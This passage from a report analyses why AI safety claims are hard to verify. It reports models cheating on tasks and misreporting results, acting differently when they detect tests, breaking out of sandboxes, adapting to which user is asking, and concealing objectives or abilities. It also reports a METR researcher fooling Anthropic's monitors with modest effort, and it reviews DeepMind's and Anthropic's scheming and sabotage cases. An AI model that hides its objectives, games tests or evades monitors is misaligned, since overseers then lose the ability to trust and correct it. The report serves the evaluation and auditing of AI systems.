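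Someone who counted these as four independent reviews would be badly misled. Four independent reviews, each as good as the strong review in the first section, would reduce a 10% chance of danger to about 1 in 5,400. If the last three only repeat the first, the chance falls only to about 1 in 46.

The other mechanisms can combine in a similar way. Suppose a regulator cannot watch night shifts, so it asks hospitals for a written procedure for responding to drug-pump alarms. Every hospital writes one, the nurses work as they did before, and an auditor confirms that the procedure exists. After a few quiet years, the regulator starts to treat the document as proof that nurses arrive in time. Safety staff spend their days keeping it up to date. When a nurse finally reports that a patient went without the drug, managers are inclined to doubt the nurse because the file is complete and the hospital's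 record is clean.

An observer could look for each mechanism separately, without waiting for an accident.

| Theory | What an observer should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rae and Alexander | People repeat tests that give bad results and accept good results at once | People question good and bad results equally |
| Meyer and Rowan | Daily work stays the same after a new procedure arrives | Staff change how they work |
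| Power | Auditors check records and leave | Auditors compare the records with a sample of the product |
| Clarke | Plans assume good weather and equipment that nobody has | Plans assume bad conditions, and the equipment is in the store |
| Edelman and colleagues | Officials cite a policy without asking whether it works | Officials ask how it has worked before relying on it |
| Rae and Provan | Safety staff keep tasks whose purpose they cannot explain | Staff drop tasks that prevent no harm |

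Of these six theories, only Edelman's has been tested on a large random sample, and that sample came from outside safety. Krieger and colleagues also cite studies of employers that support Meyer and Rowan, including some in which companies appointed managers to prevent discrimination but gave them no real authority. The evidence for probative blindness and fantasy documents consists of case studies, mostly of disasters. Rae and Provan's evidence is the ethnography, and Power acknowledged that the argument about auditing still needed more evidence. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complain that the whole field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and they want researchers to study everyday work instead of accidents.

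### What procedures are good for

A procedure can be useful even if its existence is poor evidence of safety. Clarke regards parts of the Alaskan spill plans as fine models of preparation, and says that one of their main functions was to coordinate many agencies. When state officials boarded the Exxon Valdez in the middle of the night, they knew whom to call because Alyeska had accepted responsibility in writing for the immediate response. The plan could not guarantee that the company would act promptly, however. One of the officials woke Alyeska's president, who reportedly found the news unbelievable and went back to sleep.

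Meyer and Rowan also defend some of the confidence that procedures create. They call it "in no way fraudulent" and write that it may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best when the official rules don't fit the work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

Some procedures also achieve their purpose. According to the research that Krieger and colleagues review, companies increased the number of women and minorities in management when they accepted specific targets for hiring or promoting them and had to answer for the results, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. This suggests that a procedure is more likely to work if it has a measurable goal and somebody checks whether the organisation has met it.

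Written procedures also give people something to challenge. In a 1986 case, McDowell said that Mississippi Power & Light had refused to promote her because of her sex. The company cited its rule against employing relatives, since her husband also worked there. The court compared the rule with the company's use of it. Many men whose wives worked for the company had applied for jobs without anyone invoking the rule, and its terms did not forbid her promotion. She won, partly because the company had written the rule down. Leopold had also used her employer's written policy against it, but her judge did not require the policy to work.

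## Why are safety claims about AI harder to check?

The court in McDowell's case could compare a written rule with what the company had done, and engineers can compare a drug pump with its design. A modern AI model has no such design, so a reviewer mostly has to run it and see what it does. Even many runs may be weak evidence, because customers find uses that testers never tried, developers soon release a new version, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

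### Nobody wrote the model's rules

When Boeing let MCAS move the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, somebody had to choose the new number, and a reviewer with the right documents could have found it. The developer of a language model instead writes a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers score well. Nobody decides what any particular weight should do, so a reviewer has no such decision to find.

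Developers write down how they want a model to behave, but a reviewer has to find out by experiment whether training achieved this. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes guidance in which Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed".

Reviewers of aircraft and medical devices also start with a better idea of what can go wrong. Seth and Sankarapu point out that physics and chemistry limit how these products behave and engineers know their typical failures fairly well. For example, a medical pump's battery can drain too fast. Reviewers have no comparable list of likely failures for a frontier model, which could also deliberately mislead people.

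### Testers cannot sample every use

A drug pump does one thing, so testers can reasonably try to make their tests resemble real use. But people use the same AI model to draft letters, write software and work on tasks for hours with access to a company's files, and nobody knows how common each use will be next year.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only in a kind of session that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the total. Testers who sample 10,000 real sessions at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one of these. A service that handles 100 million sessions a day would have about 1,000 of them.

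Outside researchers can rarely draw a representative sample of real conversations with a model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had to collect real conversations from public sources, and they warn that these are unlikely to match any provider's actual traffic. A developer has better records, but they show how people used the previous model, and people will find new uses for a more capable one.

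In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results apply beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together.

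### The model changes before the review ends

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced them twice by 9 November, with versions 5.1 and 5.2. Auditors who need months to reach even the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance would have struggled to finish auditing one version before the next came out.

A single release also contains several things to check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, both with an optional fast mode. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, one of two older models answers instead. A safety claim about "Fable" therefore covers three models and the software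 that switches between them, even before customers connect any tools.

Testers may not receive the version that the public gets. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testers are also short of time. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with one OpenAI model. Evaluators often need at least 20, according to a standard that several of them have adopted.

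Anthropic handles frequent releases by describing what has changed since its last safety argument. thezvi thinks this is probably unavoidable but worries that if reviewers dismiss each change as small, they could keep relying on an old argument after its evidence no longer applies. An assessor can reduce this risk by occasionally redoing the whole argument, though frequent releases take up the time needed to do so.

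### Showing that something is not there

Many of the most important claims about AI are absence claims, or claims that a system lacks some property. A developer might claim that a model has no hidden objective, or that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. One clear example can disprove such a claim, but to show that it is true, reviewers have to look for the property, fail to find it, and judge how strongly that failure supports the claim.

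Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and it then passes 1,000 independent tests that a model without the objective would always pass. How much these results should lower the 10% estimate depends on how often a model with the objective would fail a test.

| How often a model with the objective fails a test | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 passes | Remaining chance that the model has the objective |
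|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 23,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| Never | 100% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the model conceals its objective perfectly, so it passes each test exactly as often as a model with nothing to hide. Each pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying a thousand of these ratios still gives 1, so the reviewer learns nothing even from a thousand tests. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests for the same reason. This argument is the basis of Seth and Sankarapu's case against relying on behavioural tests.

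A real reviewer doesn't know which row applies. Suppose that half of the models with hidden objectives fail 1 test in 100 and the other half never fail. If a model passed a thousand tests, it would almost certainly not belong to the first half, and the chance that it had a hidden objective would fall from 10% to about 5.3%. A million more passes would leave that chance at about 5.3%. To be more confident, the reviewer would need some other reason to think that perfect concealment is unlikely.

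Such reasons are hard to quantify. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two of the reviewers compared how well the evidence fitted each possibility. They found this useful but left likelihood ratios out of the main text because the figures would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a more general version of the argument. The proof treats a model and its evaluator as two agents, each able to tell only some inputs apart. For example, a wine taster who can distinguish twenty wines can pretend to distinguish only five by giving the same answer for several of them. A taster who can distinguish only five cannot pretend to distinguish twenty, because the judge will eventually pour two wines that taste the same to her.

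Tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more, because it may be imitating a weaker model. Testing it harder doesn't help if it already makes every distinction its evaluator can. A more discerning evaluator may catch a poor imitation, but nobody can detect an exact one from behaviour alone. Mahran concludes that a developer who uses only behavioural tests to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume the model cooperated.

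The proof assumes that the model can adopt any disguise its perception makes possible, whether or not a real model could devise one. Researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker model's abilities approximately, but this falls short of a model adopting an exact imitation by itself.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that behaves well only in tests has to recognise them. Li and colleagues measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

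Model size also seems to matter. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined the internal signals of 15 models and found that these signals distinguished tests from real use more clearly in larger models.

Li and colleagues think that asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows roughly how well it could ever notice a test, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. A model could lie to hide what it knows, which they did not test for. But a score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes, so a model with something to hide would sometimes misbehave in a test it took for real use. It could avoid this by behaving well whenever it was unsure, but then it would also behave well in much of its real work.

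### Do they behave differently when they notice?

A language model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do.

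Other experiments have found larger effects. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting. Deleting passages about being tested raised the share of cases in which o3 acted covertly from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

We can use these figures to see how much test awareness might weaken the evidence. A model that misbehaves 24.2% of the time has about a 0.4% chance of passing 20 independent tests. At 13.2%, the chance is about 6%. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio of 20 clean tests falls from about 255 to 17. That is a serious loss, but a ratio of 17 is still stronger evidence than the strong review in the first section provides, and more tests would raise it.

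Newer models may be better at adjusting their behaviour when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

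Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on the rest of peralice's benchmark. When the automatic graders did flag it for cheating, it had misreported the numbers in its own code, but its explanations sounded so honest that peralice at first thought the graders had made a mistake.

Anthropic's own results are also hard to interpret. The company placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. It may behave better than the earlier versions, be better at spotting tests, or both.

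Two other results suggest that test awareness is not the whole explanation. In separate audits, Anthropic used interpretability tools to estimate how often a model's awareness of a test affected a choice it made. The estimates were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema). Yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. Awareness that affected both models about equally often can hardly explain a sixfold difference, although the two measurements come from different tests.

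The awareness figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

It isn't obvious which way a test result is skewed when a model recognises the test. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that models sometimes comply with harmful requests more readily when they treat a situation as having no real consequences. A test would then make them look more dangerous than they are. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

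Developers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, and that the company admits models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI has tested a new model by having it continue real conversations that an earlier model began. Longterm Wiki reports that models recognised these tests far less often than ordinary ones, and that the tests exposed a training bug in GPT-5.1. But Li and colleagues found a weakness in this method. The original model's style still affected whether other models judged the conversation to be real, even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

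### Models that adapt to the user

A model can also behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of what they call user awareness, in collaboration with Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. They tested Claude with 280 user identities in Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model its user's email address. The identities came in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

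Each user gave Claude about 100 items for each of four tasks: predicting what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading another answer, and responding to requests that might or might not be harmful. Every user brought the same items, so differences in the averages came from the user's identity or from chance.

With famous AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. Its grades averaged 0.11 points lower out of 10. These differences are small, but the researchers put the probability of getting them by chance below 1 in 1,000. Claude did not refuse borderline requests any less often.

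Some individuals had a much larger effect. Confidence in the first task fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and Claude was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than usual. It was suspicious of another well-known researcher 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment and think the behaviour was almost certainly an accident of training. This shows why a reviewer cannot rely on the developer's intentions.

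They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In the first task, 22 of the models were less confident with her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. When they repeated most of the full study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, AI safety researchers again had the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th.

The study measured answers to fixed questions rather than models' behavior during important work. The researchers also chose tasks that showed an effect in a pilot and dropped several that did not, so the results probably overstate how much a user's identity affects models in general. A shift of this size would weaken most tests only slightly. If a model misbehaved 10% of the time with ordinary users but only 8.5% with a known auditor, its chance of passing all 100 of 100 tests would rise from about 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 7,200. Auditors can reduce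 the problem by using ordinary accounts, but they first need to know which details the model responds to.

People checking a model are less and less likely to learn from its written reasoning that it behaves differently depending on who the user is. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time and still behaved differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

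### What behavioural tests can establish

A successful test shows that a model can do something, even if models can conceal their abilities. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in tests by the same institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. The failed attempts matter for estimating how often it succeeds, but they don't weaken the conclusion that it can carry out such attacks. The results don't show how it would do against a real network with people defending it.

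Testers have to check that a success is genuine. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a web-research test and obtained the answers, so its score did not come entirely from research.

A single test can also disprove a claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) observed frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios. These observations disprove any claim that those models never do so.

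Seth and Sankarapu, among the strongest critics of behavioural tests, accept them for narrow properties such as measured bias and robustness. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model approves loans equally often for two groups. With 10,000 representative applications from each group, the bank can measure the difference to within about 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. It can test the model on past applications, which contain little that would let it detect a test. The result applies only to similar applications, but the bank may not need anything broader.

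Some researchers go further and think tests already support certain absence claims. Mallen told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks for a long-term goal. The results above give this view some support, because they suggest that some models do not conceal everything a developer would object to. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs even when the prompt said the task measured its behaviour, and o3 acted covertly in some cases after writing that it might be in a test.

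This reasoning is weaker for a property that nobody has yet observed, because a model that hid it perfectly would produce no results to discuss. It will also need repeating for each new model. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

### Learning from real use

Releasing a model gradually gives developers evidence that no test provides. Early users do real work, so developers don't have to simulate it, and a failure affects fewer people. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and planned to widen access later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the public version's safeguards were cautious enough to sometimes block harmless requests. As with Bishop's aircraft, gradual release helps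 only if early failures are visible, survivable and repairable.

Monitoring continues the checking after a model's release. A model that hides its harmful behavior during tests to misbehave in real use must eventually do so where a monitor might see it. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others, a model that acts three times has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping notice, while a model that needs to act only once has a 1 in 10 chance. The UK institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so a figure such as 90% would need its own evidence.

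Experts disagree about how much to rely on observing models in real use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo says auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Sampling real use is a good way to learn whether test results carry over, but a poor way to prevent disasters when even one would be unacceptable.

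### Which claims can reviewers check?

Seth and Sankarapu divide claims into those that behavioural tests can support and those that need evidence from inside the model. The table below uses a finer scale, starting with the claims that are easiest to check.

| Claim | What could check it | How checkable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a particular simulated cyberattack | One genuine success | Easy |
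| Its approval rates for two groups differ by less than 2 points on a given type of application | A large, representative sample | Easy for that type of application |
| It refuses 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests | Sending the requests and marking the answers | Easy for that set; harder for new wording |
| It took no unauthorised action in its first million sessions | Full records and a monitor with a known miss rate | Moderate |
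| It behaves the same way in tests and in real use | Comparing the two, or changing whether the model thinks it is in a test | Hard |
| It cannot help someone make a biological weapon | Determined attempts by experts to draw out the ability | Hard; finding nothing proves little unless the model cooperated |
| It will cause no serious harm in any customer's product | Tests covering every use, which nobody can list | Very hard |
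| It has no hidden objective | Tests combined with evidence from inside the model | Impossible from behaviour alone if concealment is perfect |

A developer can sometimes replace a claim that is hard to check with a more modest one. Instead of claiming that a model has no hidden objective, a company could claim that the model cannot move money without a person's approval. Reviewers can check that by examining the payment system and trying to bypass the approval step, without knowing the model's objectives. The new claim holds only while the approval step stays in place and the person reads what they are approving.

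## Who checks AI developers' safety claims, and what have they found?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing objectives its developer did not intend, well enough to cause severe harm. It did not try to prove the stronger claim that the model had no hidden objective, which is hard to check. Outside reviewers found that the more modest claim was also hard to support.

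### Could Gemini have schemed?

DeepMind argues that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. It would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to exploit them. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because the model did not reliably succeed at the tasks it was given that were meant to require stealth or situational awareness.

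The argument is much stronger if a model needs both abilities to do severe harm. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if the model can do severe harm without much stealth, the assessor has to rely on the awareness tests alone, and the risk rises to 10%.

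*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

The reviewers first had to work out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind wrote that the model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define it in the paper, so they defined it themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who work on Android and Search. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the model" included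 any tools or long-term memory that people might connect to it.

Next, they looked for counter-examples to the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, without anyone at the company having to hide anything.

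Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counter-example. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often a saboteur would succeed, since ordinary checks may have caught thousands of other faulty changes. But DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and one good counter-example is enough to refute that. DeepMind might be able to defend a weaker claim, such as that they rarely can, but it would then have to estimate how rarely.

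DeepMind also had little direct evidence for this step. It labelled its support for the claim about human employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy, with no worked examples. DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus that a scheming model needs situational awareness. The reviewers thought the papers showed only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

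They were somewhat more favorable about the tests. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the same claim about real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

### Three arguments against the safety case

The reviewers then wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify using the system.

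The first criticism concerns DeepMind's use of tests. DeepMind did not show that the model performed as well as it could, and several of the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. A model in real use might also have tools and accumulated information that it lacked in the tests.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight, which DeepMind relied on without explaining what it consisted of in practice. An AI system can work much faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can read. Many copies of a model may also make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing them may get tired of false alarms, or learn to trust a system that is usually right.

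In the third, the reviewers object to judging only the finished product. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence about how a company designs its systems and manages safety, and DeepMind's case contained almost none. A company with good test results might still connect the model to something it was never tested with, and the test results wouldn't show this.

The published paper lacked much of what an engineer would expect to find with a safety case. It included no description of the system and its surroundings, no log of hazards with their causes and severity, no target for acceptable risk, and no estimate of the risk that remained. The reviewers don't know whether DeepMind lacked these documents or didn't publish them. The difference matters a great deal for judging DeepMind, but readers can't check the safety claim either way.

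This review is good evidence that the safety case's argument had gaps, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. To guard against confirmation bias, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They judged the safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the paper's authors had helped devise. They also held DeepMind to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make one or had written it as research. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and wrote that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

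The review was less useful in its timing, because it appeared about eleven months after the paper and DeepMind had limited its conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months. A faster review might have been possible, because the team, especially the members with the most relevant experience, noticed many of the main problems on first reading. The reviewers say that if they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of the three months building their own versions of it.

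### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had much more access to Anthropic, whose arguments it reviews. Since 2025, it has reviewed three of the company's assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Two are about sabotage, such as a model acting on its own to harm safety research or plant a hidden weakness in software. The third is about a model automating scientific research, which could speed up progress dangerously.

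METR has published three reviews: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private material | Unredacted report, internal review, staff interviews | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results |
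| Did METR accept that the risk was very low? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main doubt | The model might pursue bad goals without writing down its reasoning | The model may recognise tests, and its abilities may be greater than Anthropic showed | Anthropic relied on a weak staff survey |
| Objections after revisions | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor ones removed | 1 significant and 1 minor one removed |

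By a significant objection, METR means one that creates real uncertainty about part of the argument without overturning its conclusion.

Private access let METR learn things that a reader of the published report could not. While reviewing the second sabotage report, METR asked about an automatic scan Anthropic had used to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had briefly checked those by hand. Anthropic also admitted that one of its tests of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults.

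The staff survey is the clearest example of weak evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

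METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely", meant any chance below 50%. An employee who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance. Anthropic had followed up only the alarming answers, so nobody would have found out if someone had given a reassuring answer because they misread the question. The crew of Deepwater Horizon made a similar mistake when they kept testing the well until they got a good result. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

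METR called the evidence in the report "inadequate" to establish the conclusion but agreed with the conclusion anyway. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. This public record is quite good evidence about automated research, because a company that achieved it would have strong reasons to say so. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, it was also somewhat reassured by several uneventful weeks of public use. That evidence is weaker, since a model planning sabotage might wait or go unnoticed. The people who had to decide whether to release the model had no evidence from public use.

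Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's reviews. For example, after the first review of Opus 4.6, METR withdrew an objection that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. But the changes METR lists are to the argument in the reports. METR also recommended changes that could make the model's use safer, such as monitoring close to 100% of staff sessions with Claude Code instead of 10%, but its reviews don't show whether Anthropic adopted them.

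A METR researcher later tested those monitors during several weeks inside the company. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have noticed almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to escape detection. This conclusion depends on models writing down their plans. In its earlier review, METR mentioned preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring when their written reasoning was turned off.

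Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. If a company vetoes unfavourable reviews, all the published ones will be favourable, as METR's are. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. Anthropic required one change, to a passage about how it had trained Opus 4.6, and METR says the information left out did not matter much to its conclusions.

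### Are AI safety cases becoming paperwork?

Engineers with years of experience in safety cases are uneasy about how AI researchers use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers and researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what those industries do. AI companies can't rely on the reputation of safety cases in those industries unless they also use the methods.

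Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. The case for an aircraft engine's safety, they write, rests on more than test results. Its makers can also explain the design decisions that reduced the risk, and firing birds at the engine is only one step in the argument. An AI developer could record why it removed certain biological data before training, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read.

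They also found mistakes in how some researchers construct arguments. In one template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. This is like citing the pump's battery test as proof that no patient will ever go without the drug. Feakins and colleagues warn that the current approach could lead to "paper safety", in which people write safety cases to approve decisions they have already made.

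The warning is plausible, but most of the documents they examined are research proposals and sketches, and they acknowledge that the testing methods in those documents are rigorous. Habli also co-wrote the earlier review that found very little serious research into whether traditional safety cases work, so departing from the tradition doesn't prove that the AI versions are worse. AI developers also can't copy all of the tradition, because they often have to train a model to find out what a change has done, while an engine designer knows fairly well what a thicker blade will do. This limits how much a record of careful decisions can show, but such a record would still give reviewers something to check besides test results.

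Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

Ordinary documentation is less demanding than a safety case and often provides even less support for its claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded how well 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment were supported, using a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany AI models) on the Hugging Face website and from 24 reports by HELM, a project that compares language models.

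| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the worst support of the three kinds. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, and a small team sharing a free model has fewer resources for documentation than OpenAI does, so we can't use the figures to determine how many models are unsafe or how well the largest developers document theirs. But the figures do suggest that readers shouldn't assume a model card includes evidence for its safety claims.

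### How much access do evaluators get?

Evaluators need information from the developer and enough time, as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these. Its three levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit provides.

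| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries, read the model's reasoning, turn off safety filters | The developer's standing instructions to the model; basic statements about its own test results | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's data and see how probable each output was | Detailed test methods; settings used in the product | At least 20 working days |
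| AL3 | Also inspect and change all the model's internals | Full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Retraining helps evaluators because a model may refuse to demonstrate an ability it has. If a small amount of extra training makes it perform a dangerous task well, the ability was probably there already. Evaluators who can see the probabilities of different outputs can estimate how likely rare behaviour is without waiting for it to happen.

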